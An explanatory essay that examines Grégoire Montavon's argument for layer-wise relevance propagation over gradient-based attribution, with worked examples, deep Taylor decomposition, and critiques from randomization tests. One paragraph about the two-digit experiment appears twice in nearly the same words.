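# Grégoire Montavon's case for relevance propagation over plain gradients in explaining neural networks

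## What do gradients and relevance propagation measure, and what does Montavon claim?

Grégoire Montavon is a machine learning researcher who works on explaining the predictions of neural networks. He earned his doctorate at the Technische Universität Berlin. According to the Berlin Institute for the Foundations of Learning and Data (BIFOLD), he became a professor at the Charité, Berlin's university hospital, in April 2025, and his group there develops explanation methods for medical experts.

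An image classifier turns a picture's pixel values into one score per class. *Tutorial* (Montavon, 2016), a worked example in code, runs a photograph of a castle through VGG-16, a widely used image network, and gets a score of 11.0 for "castle" and 9.5 for "church". Attribution means working out how much each pixel contributed to the 11.0. It gives each input feature a number, called its relevance score. For pictures, one can draw these scores over the image as a heatmap.

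Researchers want these numbers largely because a model can be right for a bad reason. The tutorial *Methods for interpreting and understanding deep neural networks* (Montavon, Samek and Müller, 2018) describes a classifier that recognised horses about as accurately as a deep network did. Heatmaps showed that it relied mostly on a copyright tag that appeared on many of the horse photographs. A heatmap can expose such a flaw only if its numbers reflect what the model used. Montavon and his co-authors argue that plain gradients do this badly and that layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) does it better.

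### One neuron, five sets of scores

The gradient is the list of rates at which the output changes when each input changes slightly. Neural network software computes it anyway during training, so it is cheap. Sensitivity analysis squares each entry. With f(x) for the output and Rᵢ for the score of feature i:

Rᵢ = (∂f/∂xᵢ)²

Gradient × input multiplies each rate by the feature's own value:

Rᵢ = xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ

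Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which Sebastian Bach, Alexander Binder, Montavon and three colleagues introduced in 2015, starts from the output score f(x) and passes it backward through the network one layer at a time. Each neuron divides the relevance it receives among the neurons that feed it. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (Samek, Montavon and colleagues, 2020) compares this to Kirchhoff's laws for electrical circuits, because whatever flows into a neuron flows out again. If this property, called conservation, holds at every neuron, it holds for the whole network, and the pixel scores add up to f(x).

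A propagation rule fixes how a neuron divides its relevance. Write aⱼ for the activation of neuron j, wⱼₖ for the weight that connects it to neuron k in the layer above, and Rₖ for the relevance that has arrived at k. The simplest rule, LRP-0, gives each input a share in proportion to what it added to the neuron's weighted sum:

Rⱼ = Σₖ [ aⱼwⱼₖ / Σⱼ aⱼwⱼₖ ] · Rₖ

LRP-γ comes from Montavon, Binder and colleagues (2019), in *Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*. It tilts the division towards inputs that pushed the neuron up. Here wⱼₖ⁺ is the weight if it is positive and zero otherwise:

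Rⱼ = Σₖ [ aⱼ(wⱼₖ + γwⱼₖ⁺) / Σⱼ aⱼ(wⱼₖ + γwⱼₖ⁺) ] · Rₖ

The z+ rule ignores negative weights altogether:

Rⱼ = Σₖ [ aⱼwⱼₖ⁺ / Σⱼ aⱼwⱼₖ⁺ ] · Rₖ

Samek, Arras and colleagues point out in *Explaining the Decisions of Convolutional and Recurrent Neural Networks* that LRP-γ becomes LRP-0 when γ is zero and approaches z+ as γ grows without limit.

Suppose a neuron has inputs 1 and 2, weights 3 and −1, and no bias (a constant that many neurons add to their sum). It uses the ReLU activation, which leaves positive sums unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero, so its output is 3·1 − 1·2 = 1.

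| Method | Input 1 | Input 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared gradient | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Gradient × input | 3 | −2 | 1 |
| LRP-0 | 3 | −2 | 1 |
| LRP-γ with γ = 1 | 1.5 | −0.5 | 1 |
| z+ rule | 1 | 0 | 1 |

In the LRP-γ row, setting γ = 1 doubles the positive weight to 6 and leaves the negative one at −1. The contributions are then 6 and −2, which sum to 4, so the shares are 6/4 and −2/4.

In the first row, input 2 gets a positive score even though it pulled the output down, because squaring removes the sign. The row also stays the same as long as the neuron is active. If input 2 is set to zero, so that it contributes nothing, the output rises to 3 but the squared gradients remain 9 and 1, while gradient × input gives 3 and 0. Samek and colleagues make the same complaint about linear models in general, where the sensitivity score depends only on the weight and so doesn't change with the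 input.

Samek and colleagues prove in the 2020 review that gradient × input and LRP-0 agree in any ReLU network without biases, however deep. In such networks, LRP with its simplest rule is therefore a gradient method, and any advantage propagation has over gradient × input must come from the other rules. In practice people mix the rules. Montavon's castle example uses LRP-0 nearest the output, LRP-ε in the middle layers, and LRP-γ in the lower layers. LRP-ε adds a small amount to the denominator for stability and discards some relevance by design. Biases absorb a little more, so the resulting heatmap conserves relevance only approximately.

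### Slope and value

The tutorial's main argument against sensitivity analysis is that its scores divide up the function's steepness at a point rather than its value. The scores are squared partial derivatives, so they sum to ‖∇f(x)‖², the squared length of the gradient. For the neuron above, this sum is 10, while the function's value is 1.

Montavon and colleagues illustrate the difference on a network trained on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The sensitivity heatmaps are scattered and focus little on the strokes that define the digit. In their reading, such a map shows which pixels would make the digit belong more or less to its class, but the user had asked what makes it belong there.

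The mathematics of this argument is beyond dispute, and it rules out the squared gradient for anyone who wants contributions. But the argument is weaker than it may seem, for two reasons. First, some users do want the slope. A doctor who asks which change would most improve a patient's predicted outcome is asking about rates of change. Second, LRP heatmaps are not strictly about the function's value. In his code example, Montavon finds that LRP marks two bars of empty background beside a handwritten 3. He explains these marks by what would change the classification, since the 3 would likely turn into an 8 if those pixels were different.

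More importantly, the argument doesn't apply to gradient × input. In a ReLU network without biases, multiplying the whole input by a positive number multiplies the output by the same number, so the gradient × input scores add up to exactly f(x). Montavon and colleagues object to this method for a different reason. On their MNIST network, 38% of the total relevance was negative, which they call far more than the share of pixels that were truly evidence against the digit.

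They give no count of those pixels, and the share of negative relevance under LRP depends heavily on the setting α. The tutorial's general rule weights positive contributions by α and negative ones by β, with α − β = 1. The z+ rule is the case α = 1, β = 0, so it is also called LRP-α1β0. The heatmaps contained no negative relevance at α = 1, about 5% at α = 2, and about 30% at α = 3, where it appeared in seemingly random places. The tutorial recommends α = 2 for this example based on how the heatmaps looked, though that may well be the right choice.

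### Deep Taylor decomposition

Is there a principled way to choose between the rules? Montavon, Bach and colleagues (2015), in *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition*, tried to derive them from the Taylor expansion, the standard way of approximating a function from its value and gradient at some nearby reference point. Choose a reference point x̃ where the function is zero, a root point, and the output becomes a sum of one term per feature plus a remainder:

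Rᵢ = (xᵢ − x̃ᵢ) · ∂f/∂xᵢ, with the gradient taken at x̃

Montavon and colleagues give the example of a photograph of a building, with a root point that is the same photograph with the building blurred out. The difference between the two contains only the building, so only the building can receive relevance. Gradient × input is the special case where the root point lies right next to the all-zero input. That point has almost nothing in common with the photograph, and they attribute the excess of negative relevance to this distance.

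Finding a better root point for a whole network is hard. Searching for the nearest one is slow for a large model, and the search may fail because the optimisation can get stuck. Even if it finds a nearby zero, that point may well be an adversarial example, an input altered so slightly that a person sees no change while the output collapses. The difference x − x̃ is then meaningless speckle. Samek and colleagues add that a prediction combines effects from neurons that respond to a few inputs with effects from neurons that respond to many, and a single linear expansion cannot capture both. Deep networks also have erratic gradients, which affect any expansion of the whole function.

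Deep Taylor decomposition avoids the search for a root point by expanding one neuron at a time. Suppose the relevance Rₖ propagated to neuron k equals aₖcₖ, the neuron's activation times a positive constant. This is trivially true at the output, where the constant is 1. Rₖ is then a rescaled ReLU function of the neuron's inputs, zero on one side of a hinge and linear on the other. If the bias is zero or negative, a root point exists and has an explicit formula. The expansion has no remainder because the function is linear all the way to the hinge.

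What remains is to pick a direction v in which to move the inputs until the neuron switches off. Whatever the direction, the share that goes to input j works out as

Rⱼ←ₖ = [ vⱼwⱼₖ / Σⱼ vⱼwⱼₖ ] · Rₖ

The z+ rule comes from searching for a root along a path that keeps inputs with negative weights fixed and shrinks inputs with positive weights towards zero. The path always reaches a root, because only the inputs with negative weights are left at its end. It also never makes an input negative, which matters because ReLU activations cannot be negative. Substituting this direction into the formula gives the z+ rule.

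In the example neuron, holding input 2 at 2 and lowering input 1 until 3x₁ − 2 = 0 gives a root at x₁ = 2/3. The displacement is (1/3, 0), and multiplying it by the weights gives relevance scores of (1, 0). Shrinking both inputs proportionally leads to the origin instead and gives LRP-0's scores, (3, −2). The shortest path to a root ends at (0.7, 2.1) and gives (0.9, 0.1). The 2015 paper calls this the w²-rule, and its scores are the squared gradients scaled down to add up to 1. The inhibiting input still gets positive relevance, so giving a sensitivity map the right total does not resolve all of Montavon's objections.

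Propagation can continue downwards only if the relevance in the next layer is again an activation times a constant. Montavon and colleagues argue that this approximately holds, because the supposed constant depends on the activations only through two nested sums, which dilute the effect of any single activation. This is a plausibility argument, and later critics have challenged it. The theory also doesn't specify the direction in which to search for a root point, so choosing a propagation rule becomes choosing a root point. That is some progress, because one can check whether a root point is close to the data and is a valid input.

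### The two-digit experiment

The 2015 paper tests the idea on a small problem in which each image shows two MNIST digits side by side. One is a distractor between 4 and 9, and the network must detect whether the other is a digit from 0 to 3. Montavon and colleagues trained a network with 400 hidden units to output 100 if such a digit is present and 0 if not, keeping all biases at zero or below, as the theory requires. Images with such a digit should score about 100, so a method that conserves relevance should assign a total of about 100 units to each of these images.

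They compared sensitivity analysis, an ordinary Taylor expansion at the nearest root, and deep Taylor decomposition with two rules, the w²-rule and the zᴮ-rule. The zᴮ-rule is a version for pixels that accounts for the darkest and brightest values a pixel can have. Every method, including sensitivity analysis, put most of its relevance on the correct digit.

Sensitivity analysis does not distribute the output, so its sums have no fixed relation to the 100. The ordinary Taylor expansion lost a large fraction of the relevance, while both deep Taylor rules conserved it. Sensitivity maps were also patchy and placed a considerable amount of relevance along the empty image border. The w²-rule gave blurred maps that did not quite line up with the strokes, while the zᴮ maps were blurred but complete and well aligned. With a second layer, the maps from sensitivity analysis and the ordinary expansion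 became noisy as well as incomplete, but the deep Taylor maps looked much the same.

I would not treat the totals as evidence, and the paper's argument doesn't need them, because the authors had already proved that their rules conserve relevance on this kind of network. The plots of the totals only confirm that proof. The results for the border pixels and the second layer are more informative because no theorem guaranteed them, but they come from a toy task and were judged by eye.

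The totals are weak evidence for the method, because the authors had already proved that their rules conserve relevance on this kind of network, and the plots confirm that proof. The results for the border pixels and the second layer are stronger evidence, since no theorem guaranteed them, but they come from a toy task and were judged by eye.

Montavon and colleagues also acknowledge that conservation is not enough. If every pixel gets an equal share of the output, f(x)/d for an image of d pixels, the scores add up correctly but explain nothing. The same is true if the first pixel gets the entire output. Both assignments also meet the paper's stricter standard of consistency, which requires that no score be negative. Montavon and colleagues doubt that anyone could list every property a good heatmap needs, and they rely on the choice of algorithm to supply the rest. Conservation also can't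 identify the best scores for the example neuron, because (3, −2), (1.5, −0.5), (1, 0) and an uninformative (0.5, 0.5) all sum to 1.

### Three claims in one

Montavon's case against gradients combines claims that need different kinds of evidence. The claim that gradients measure the wrong quantity can be checked with algebra. It is true of the squared gradient if the user wants to know how much each input contributed to the output, but it is not true of gradient × input in ReLU networks without biases.

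The claim that gradients are noisy also has consequences for other methods. If a deep network's gradient changes sharply between nearly identical inputs, then so does gradient × input, and so does LRP-0 wherever it is equivalent to gradient × input. Whether this happens, and whether rules such as LRP-γ prevent it, depends on how real networks behave.

Montavon also claims that gradient heatmaps are less faithful, meaning that they are worse at picking out the features the model uses. The usual test of faithfulness, pixel-flipping, deletes features from the most to the least relevant and records how fast the output falls. In the tutorial's MNIST version, LRP with α = 2 and β = 1 did better than both sensitivity analysis and gradient × input. A smooth heatmap with the right total could still fail such a test, and the result depends partly on what replaces the deleted pixels.

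## Why does he call gradients noisy, and what does propagation change?

Montavon calls gradients noisy because a deep network's slope can differ greatly between two inputs that look alike and get almost the same score. Software computes the gradient exactly, so this noise is not measurement error. The term for the problem, shattered gradients, comes from *The Shattered Gradients Problem* (Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues, 2017), a paper about why very deep networks are hard to train. Montavon and his co-authors borrowed the term for their work on explaining neural networks.

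### Gradients that look like static

Balduzzi and colleagues started with a network that takes one number in and gives one number out, with 200 ReLU neurons in each hidden layer and random, untrained weights. They computed its slope at 256 evenly spaced inputs between −2 and 2. With a single hidden layer, the slope varied like a random walk, so neighbouring inputs had similar slopes. With 24 layers, it looked like white noise, where knowing one value doesn't help predict the next.

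The explanation comes from counting paths. In a ReLU network, the gradient is a sum over all the paths from input to output. Each path contributes the product of its weights, but only if every neuron along it is active. Balduzzi and colleagues assume that an input activates half the neurons in each layer and that a quarter of the neurons are active for both of two inputs. So half the neurons active for one input are also active for the other. Over L layers, the shared fraction of paths shrinks to 1/2ᴸ, and so does the correlation between the two gradients. After ten layers, the correlation is about 0.001.

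That formula describes typical pairs of inputs. Two nearly identical photographs will share more of their active neurons than a typical pair, so 1/2ᴸ does not give the correlation between their gradients. The experiment with evenly spaced inputs is more relevant to explanation.

Many modern networks also have skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output. Skip connections alone only slow the decay, to (3/4)ᴸ. Combined with batch normalisation, which rescales activations to a standard range, they change it from exponential to roughly 1/√L. For a 100-layer network with both, the theory predicts a correlation of 0.1, or 0.7 if the designer also shrinks each layer's contribution to a tenth. Without skip connections, the correlation at that depth is indistinguishable from zero. Balduzzi and colleagues also tested image networks of up to 50 layers on CIFAR-10, a collection of small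 colour photographs. The gradients for a batch of 256 pictures lost their structure with depth in the plain networks but kept it in those with skip connections.

So the argument from shattering is much weaker for a residual network than for a plain one, though a correlation of 0.1 is still low. A bigger gap is that the whole analysis applies to networks before training, while people use heatmaps to explain trained networks. Balduzzi and colleagues say that shattering should decrease during training.

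### Trained networks

Samek and colleagues offer some evidence on trained networks. They fed VGG-16 consecutive frames of a video of an athlete lifting a barbell, and tracked the score for "barbell" and its gradient. The gradient changed much faster than the score, so they argue that an explanation built on it would flicker too. This is the right kind of test, but it covers only one video, and VGG-16 has no skip connections, so one would expect the problem to be worst in this sort of network. *AttnLRP* (2024) also blames noisy gradients for the low faithfulness it reports for gradient × input in transformers, which do have skip connections.

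Montavon and colleagues turn the complaint into a requirement they call continuity: if two inputs are nearly equivalent, their explanations should be too. They measure violations by taking the total change in the scores between two inputs, dividing by the distance between the inputs, and looking for the largest value:

max ‖R(x) − R(x′)‖₁ / ‖x − x′‖₂

Montavon and his co-authors gradually moved a handwritten 2 from left to right across an image and added up the relevance in each quarter. The scores from sensitivity analysis swung sharply as the digit moved, while those from LRP with α = 2 and β = 1 changed smoothly.

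I find this less convincing than the barbell video because the comparison leaves out gradient × input. Sensitivity analysis differs from LRP in squaring the gradient, dropping the sign and ignoring the pixel values, so we can't tell from the experiment which of these differences produced the swings.

### The larger of two numbers

A second example in the tutorial is small enough to work by hand. The function is max(x₁, x₂) for inputs that are zero or positive, and Montavon and colleagues build it from three hidden ReLU neurons:

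f(x) = max(0, 0.5·max(0, x₁ − x₂) + 0.5·max(0, x₂ − x₁) + 0.5·max(0, x₁ + x₂))

At (1, 0.9) the hidden neurons output 0.1, 0 and 1.9, and the network outputs 0.05 + 0 + 0.95 = 1. Near this point the function equals x₁, so its gradient is (1, 0) and gradient × input is also (1, 0). At (0.9, 1) both become (0, 1). This small change in the inputs moves all the credit from x₁ to x₂, although the output is 1 at both points.

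The z+ rule, which ignores negative weights, first gives the hidden neurons relevances of 0.05, 0 and 0.95. The neuron for x₁ − x₂ has a positive weight only on x₁, so x₁ receives all of its 0.05. The neuron for x₁ + x₂ splits its 0.95 in the ratio 1 to 0.9, giving 0.5 to x₁ and 0.45 to x₂. The totals are (0.55, 0.45), and at (0.9, 1) they are (0.45, 0.55).

Gradient × input scores about 14 on the continuity measure between these two points, and z+ scores about 1.4. If the points move closer together, to (1, 0.99) and (0.99, 1), the score for gradient × input rises to about 141, while the score for z+ stays at 1.4.

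For someone asking about contributions, the z+ scores seem more sensible to me than (1, 0). It would be odd to attribute the whole output to x₁ when deleting x₁ only lowers the output to 0.9. The jump isn't necessarily a fault, though, since (1, 0) correctly reflects that nudging x₂ at that point has no effect on the output.

### What removes the jump

Conservation can't be the reason the noise disappears, because (1, 0) and (0.55, 0.45) both add up to the output. Passing relevance back layer by layer isn't enough either, since LRP-0 does that and still matches gradient × input in this bias-free network.

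Samek and colleagues have an equation that shows what does matter. Write each neuron's relevance as its activation times a factor, Rⱼ = aⱼcⱼ. Leaving out biases, LRP-γ passes these factors down as follows:

cⱼ = Σₖ (wⱼₖ + γwⱼₖ⁺) · [ max(0, Σⱼ aⱼwⱼₖ) / Σⱼ aⱼ(wⱼₖ + γwⱼₖ⁺) ] · cₖ

This has the same form as the chain rule that software uses to compute gradients. When γ is zero, the bracket equals 1 if neuron k is active and 0 if it is not, which is the derivative of the ReLU. So c is the gradient, and the relevance is gradient × input. When γ is positive, the bracket can also take values between 0 and 1, and it falls gradually to 0 as the neuron approaches the point where it switches off.

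At (1, 0.9), the neuron for x₁ − x₂ holds only 0.05 of the relevance. LRP-0 divides its two contributions, 1 and −0.9, by their sum of 0.1, giving shares of 10 and −9. The neuron therefore sends 0.5 to x₁ and −0.45 to x₂. Added to the 0.5 and 0.45 from the neuron for x₁ + x₂, this gives (1, 0). As x₁ and x₂ get closer, the neuron's relevance shrinks but its shares grow in proportion, so it still sends about 0.5 to x₁ and −0.5 to x₂ until it switches off and the neuron for x₂ − x₁ becomes active.

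With γ = 1 the contributions are 2 and −0.9, which sum to 1.1. The shares drop to about 1.8 and −0.8, and the neuron sends only 0.09 and −0.04. The sum no longer approaches zero when x₁ and x₂ are equal, so the neuron's influence fades out before it switches off. Any positive γ removes the jump in this example, and larger values make the change gentler:

| Rule | Scores at (1, 0.9) | Scores at (0.9, 1) |
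|---|---|---|
| LRP-0, or gradient × input | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| LRP-γ with γ = 0.25 | (0.68, 0.32) | (0.32, 0.68) |
| LRP-γ with γ = 1 | (0.59, 0.41) | (0.41, 0.59) |
| z+ rule | (0.55, 0.45) | (0.45, 0.55) |

Samek and colleagues liken this to SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over many slightly altered copies of the input. LRP instead smooths inside the network and needs only one backward pass. Samek and colleagues also point out that the equation describes a gradient biased towards positive values, as in the older methods DeconvNet and Guided Backprop. A heatmap can therefore look cleaner because the rule has smoothed the gradient or because it has reduced the weight of evidence against the class, and you can't tell which by looking at it.

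The amount of negative relevance also depends on the propagation rule. LRP conserves the output equally well with α = 2 and α = 3, yet on MNIST the share of negative relevance at α = 3 was fairly close to that of gradient × input.

### How far the smoothing goes

Binder, Takmil-Homayouni and Dogan (2025) support part of this mathematically in *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions*. They write LRP as a product of matrices, one per layer, as the chain rule does for the gradient, and derive a limit on how large the result can get. For the gradient, the limit is a product that includes the size of every layer's weights, so large weights allow large gradients. For the α-β rule, the limit doesn't depend on the weights, because the rule divides the contributions to each neuron by their total. They compare this to gradient clipping, which caps gradients during training.

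For the z+ rule, the limit keeps every score between 0 and the output's value, however deep the network is. The limits for other settings are much looser. With β = 1, which the tutorial recommends for MNIST, the limit on total positive relevance after 16 layers is about two billion times the output. The theorem allows totals that large, though I assume real heatmaps come nowhere near them. These limits also apply only to the size of the scores, so a small score can still change abruptly.

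For LRP-γ, Binder and colleagues need γ to be large enough that negative contributions cannot bring a neuron's denominator close to zero, the same danger as in the max example. The supplement to the 2026 version, *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions*, reports that faithfulness got worse on three image networks, including the residual network ResNet-50, when γ was too low or β too high. For one picture of a tricycle, run through the transformer SwinV2-Tiny, it gives γ = 10 as an example of too low a setting and γ = 1000 as an appropriate one. At γ = 1000, the rule almost entirely ignores negative contributions.

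LRP can also produce noisy heatmaps. Samek, Montavon and their colleagues trained VGG-16 to estimate people's ages from photographs and applied LRP-ε, a close relative of LRP-0, in every layer. They found the heatmap overly complex, with frequent changes of sign over short distances, and made the same criticism of the gradient's heatmap. They advised trying other settings, starting with different rules for different layers.

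Even with α = 2, which did well on the sliding digit, propagation gave noisy heatmaps on a fully connected MNIST network. Montavon and colleagues cleaned these up by averaging the heatmaps of 25 slightly shifted copies of each image. They warn that too many shifts can produce erratic predictions and change how much evidence each image receives. Montavon's claim that propagation avoids gradient noise therefore depends on the propagation rule and the type of network.

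### One function, three explanations

In a 2019 book chapter, Montavon compares a gradient-based technique with a propagation-based one on conservation, continuity and implementation invariance. Implementation invariance requires two networks that compute the same function to receive the same attributions. He tests both the finished explanation and the intermediate layers to see how the explanation forms from the network's output back to its input.

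Mukund Sundararajan, Ankur Taly and Qiqi Yan, who proposed Integrated Gradients in 2017, objected that LRP violates implementation invariance. A gradient depends only on the function the network computes, but a propagation rule also depends on how the network's neurons are wired together.

The maximum of two numbers shows how much this can matter. The calculation below does not come from any of these papers. For nonnegative inputs, max(x₁, x₂) also equals x₂ + max(0, x₁ − x₂) and x₁ + max(0, x₂ − x₁). Both are easy to build as ReLU networks that give the same output as the tutorial's network for every such input.

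| Network | z+ at (1, 0.9) | z+ at (0.9, 1) | Gradient × input at (1, 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tutorial's three neurons | (0.55, 0.45) | (0.45, 0.55) | (1, 0) |
| x₂ + max(0, x₁ − x₂) | (0.1, 0.9) | (0, 1) | (1, 0) |
| x₁ + max(0, x₂ − x₁) | (1, 0) | (0.9, 0.1) | (1, 0) |

In the second network at (1, 0.9), the neuron for x₁ − x₂ receives 0.1 of the relevance and passes it all to x₁, while the remaining 0.9 goes straight to x₂. So x₁ gets only a tenth of the relevance, even though it is the larger input. In the third network the neuron for x₂ − x₁ is off, so x₁ gets all of it. These scores all conserve the output, and the z+ scores change continuously in all three networks. A method can therefore satisfy both conservation and continuity and still give x₁ anything from a tenth of the relevance to all of it.

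The tutorial's network gives sensible scores because it happens to treat x₁ and x₂ alike. One can reach the same scores without looking inside any network by starting from (0, 0), adding the inputs one at a time, and averaging what each input adds over the two possible orders. If x₁ comes first, it adds 1 and x₂ adds nothing, and if x₂ comes first, it adds 0.9 and x₁ adds 0.1. The averages, called Shapley values, are (0.55, 0.45). They depend only on the function, so continuity and implementation invariance are compatible, at least here.

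Defenders of LRP usually reply by pointing to canonization, which means rewriting a network in a standard form before applying the rules. *Optimizing Explanations by Network Canonization and Hyperparameter Search* (2023) acknowledges that many explanation methods break implementation invariance. It gives this as one of two reasons why rule-based methods struggle with modern architectures, along with the large number of settings to choose from. Batch normalisation is a typical case. After training, such a layer only multiplies each activation by a fixed number and adds another, so one can fold it into the weights of a neighbouring layer without changing the output. Binder and colleagues assume this step in their analysis.

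Canonization removes differences of that sort. Some other changes don't affect the z+ scores in the first place, such as reordering the neurons in a layer, or doubling a ReLU neuron's bias and incoming weights while halving its outgoing weights. But folding layers together doesn't help with the three networks in the table, whose scores differ even though they already consist of plain linear and ReLU layers. I don't know how often trained networks differ in this way, since two of them will rarely compute exactly the same function.

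A bolder reply would be to reject the requirement. The second network does take x₂ as its base and add the excess of x₁, so (0.1, 0.9) is a fair description of how it works. But this reply is hard for Montavon and colleagues to defend, because they say in the tutorial that they want a functional understanding of a model, one that characterises its "black-box behavior" without trying to explain its inner workings. The three networks behave identically, so by that standard they should get the same explanation.

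## Do propagation rules explain the network or only produce cleaner heatmaps?

The z+ rule can give different scores to networks that compute the same function. It would be more serious if networks that compute different functions could get the same heatmap. Julius Adebayo and colleagues proposed a test for this in 2018. They replaced the last layer's weights in a trained network with random numbers and recomputed its heatmap for an image. Then they randomized the layer below as well, and continued down to the input. The network's predictions soon become meaningless, so a heatmap that explains them ought to change. They measured the change with SSIM, an index of how similar two images look, which equals 1 for identical images.

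Guided Backprop failed to explain the network, because its heatmaps stayed the same after the last layer's trained weights were replaced with random ones. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2020) found in *When Explanations Lie* that most versions of LRP have the same problem.

### Which methods failed

Sixt and colleagues used 200 images to test VGG-16, ResNet-50 and a six-layer network trained on CIFAR-10. When they explained a randomly chosen class instead of the correct one, one group of methods gave almost the same heatmap, with a structural similarity (SSIM) very close to 1. The other methods scored between 0.4 and 0.8. The methods split into the same two groups when the researchers randomized the networks' weights. For one picture, the z+ heatmaps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" were practically identical.

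They also devised a test that doesn't change the weights. It starts with two random sets of relevance scores at a high layer, passes both down through the network, and measures the cosine similarity of the results, which is 1 when one result is a multiple of the other. Sixt and colleagues report values of at least 0.99 for every method except LRP-0 and DeepLIFT, a propagation method that compares each activation with its value for a reference input. The methods that failed include LRP with α = 2 and β = 1, the setting that Montavon's tutorial recommends for MNIST. Even on the six-layer network, the median for z+ was above 0.999999.

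LRP-0 passes because it is equivalent to gradient × input. So the rule that still depends on the later layers also has the noise that Montavon wants to avoid.

### Why the later layers stop mattering

The z+ rule turns each layer into a matrix of shares, none of them negative. Suppose that every layer has two neurons. The first passes 80% of its relevance to the first neuron below and 20% to the second, while the second passes on 40% and 60%. As a matrix, with one column for each upper neuron, this is

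[ 0.8  0.4 ]
[ 0.2  0.6 ]

Now explain two different outputs, one that puts all the relevance on the first neuron and one that puts it all on the second:

| Layers passed | Starting from the first neuron | Starting from the second neuron |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| 1 | (0.8, 0.2) | (0.4, 0.6) |
| 2 | (0.72, 0.28) | (0.56, 0.44) |
| 5 | (0.670, 0.330) | (0.660, 0.340) |
| 10 | (0.667, 0.333) | (0.667, 0.333) |

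Each layer mixes the relevance and shrinks the difference to 40% of what it was. Multiplying ten of these matrices together gives, to three decimals,

[ 0.667  0.667 ]
[ 0.333  0.333 ]

A matrix has rank one when all its columns are multiples of a single column. This one always produces a result in the proportions 2 to 1, whatever scores go into it, and only the result's size and sign can vary. Researchers usually rescale a heatmap before drawing it, which removes the differences in size.

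Sixt and colleagues prove that a long product of non-negative matrices approaches rank one under fairly mild conditions. One condition is that no two columns are orthogonal, which for non-negative columns means that any two neurons must pass relevance to at least one neuron in common. Convolutional layers come closer to violating this condition because each neuron passes relevance only to a small patch of the image. In these layers, the heatmap converges quickly within each patch and more slowly across the whole image.

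The shares still depend on the image and the lower layers, so a z+ heatmap can trace an animal's outline neatly while containing almost no information about which animal the network recognised.

Negative shares remove the guarantee of convergence. If the two columns are (3, −2) and (−1, 2), which also sum to 1, the two starting points give (11, −10) and (−5, 6) after two layers. These are easy to tell apart, but some scores are already about ten times the output they are supposed to divide. Sixt and colleagues saw a similar trade-off in real networks, where LRP stopped converging when α and β were large enough, but its heatmaps became rather noisy.

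DeepLIFT avoids convergence by tracking positive and negative relevance separately and letting each feed into the other at every layer. When the researchers removed this mixing to check that it was the reason, the method converged, as their theory predicted.

### The right object, whatever the answer

In 2022, Leila Arras and colleagues reported that z+ heatmaps highlighted the right objects in CLEVR, a dataset of computer-generated scenes with questions about them. They suggested that the convergence problem might matter mainly in networks with very many layers.

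Sixt and Landgraf (2022), in *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition*, trained the same type of network, which answered 93.47% of the questions correctly. They then compared 1,000 z+ heatmaps for the correct answer with heatmaps for a wrong answer of the same kind, such as "cube" instead of "sphere". The heatmaps looked the same for both answers, but they changed when the network was given a different question.

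Sixt and Landgraf trace this to the network's design. The network combines an encoding of the question with the image features midway through, so a new question changes the activations, which the z+ shares depend on. The heatmap can therefore highlight the object that the question is about without explaining the answer. I think this is the strongest result against z+, because someone checking the heatmaps by eye would have approved of them.

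### What is left of deep Taylor decomposition

The same paper examines the theory behind the propagation rules. A ReLU network divides its inputs into regions and is exactly linear within each one. A first-order Taylor expansion is exact only if the root point lies in the same region as the input, since the slope may be quite different elsewhere. Sixt and Landgraf prove that expanding layer by layer doesn't enlarge the region where the root point can lie. This undercuts one of the main reasons for the layer-by-layer approach, which was to avoid the full network's tiny regions and erratic slopes.

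Their next two results concern how the root point varies with the input:

- If the root point stays fixed when the layer's input changes slightly, the whole procedure reduces to the gradient multiplied by the difference between the input and the root point. With a root at zero, this is gradient × input.
- If the root point moves with the input, its own rate of change enters the formula. The theory puts almost no limits on that rate, so a suitable choice of root points can justify virtually any explanation.

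Even a single neuron leaves a lot of freedom in choosing the root point. For the earlier example neuron, with inputs 1 and 2 and weights 3 and −1, the point (0.933, 2.8) is a valid root because 3 × 0.933 − 2.8 is zero up to rounding and neither coordinate is negative. A Taylor expansion at that point gives scores of about (0.2, 0.8), so the second input gets most of the credit even though it lowered the output.

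Sixt and Landgraf also checked where the usual rules place their root points, using a small random network with three layers and 1,000 random inputs. With LRP-γ at γ = 1, only 38.7% of the root points had the same gradient as the input, which they must have to be in the same region. None of the rules they tested reached 100%. The network was untrained, so the percentage is weak evidence about real models, but one counterexample is enough to show that the rules don't guarantee valid root points.

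This damages Montavon's claim that deep Taylor decomposition gives LRP a principled foundation in deep networks. It also affects newer work, since *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (2025) notes that AttnLRP uses the same theory to derive a rule for attention layers. But much of Montavon's case does not depend on the theory. Relevance is conserved because the shares add up to 1, and the continuity of the scores in the max example follows from arithmetic. Whether a heatmap picks out the features a model uses is an empirical question.

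Game theory might also give LRP a different foundation. *Playing the network backward* (Zimmermann, Berend and colleagues, 2026) describes backward attribution as a two-player game on the network's graph, and derives both gradients and the whole α-β family of LRP rules from it. Since the game yields both, this derivation doesn't by itself favour LRP over gradients.

### Is the randomization test fair?

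Montavon co-wrote the main reply, *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022). It starts from two results that seem to conflict. Guided Backprop and several LRP variants did badly in tests that randomize the network's weights, but clearly beat gradient methods in tests that cover parts of the image.

One of their explanations is that SSIM favors noisy heatmaps. The index depends on how two heatmaps vary together, and two patterns of independent random noise don't vary together at all. A method that outputs only random noise would therefore get an excellent score. Gradients in deep networks resemble noise, which may be part of the reason they pass.

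They also argue that randomizing the upper layers leaves much of the network's behaviour in place. If the lower layers don't respond to a patch of grass, the layers above can't either, so a good heatmap should leave the grass blank before and after the randomization. Strong activations also tend to stay influential. If one group of neurons has activations ten times as strong as those of another group of the same size, their theorem gives the weaker group at most about a 3% chance of contributing more under random weights.

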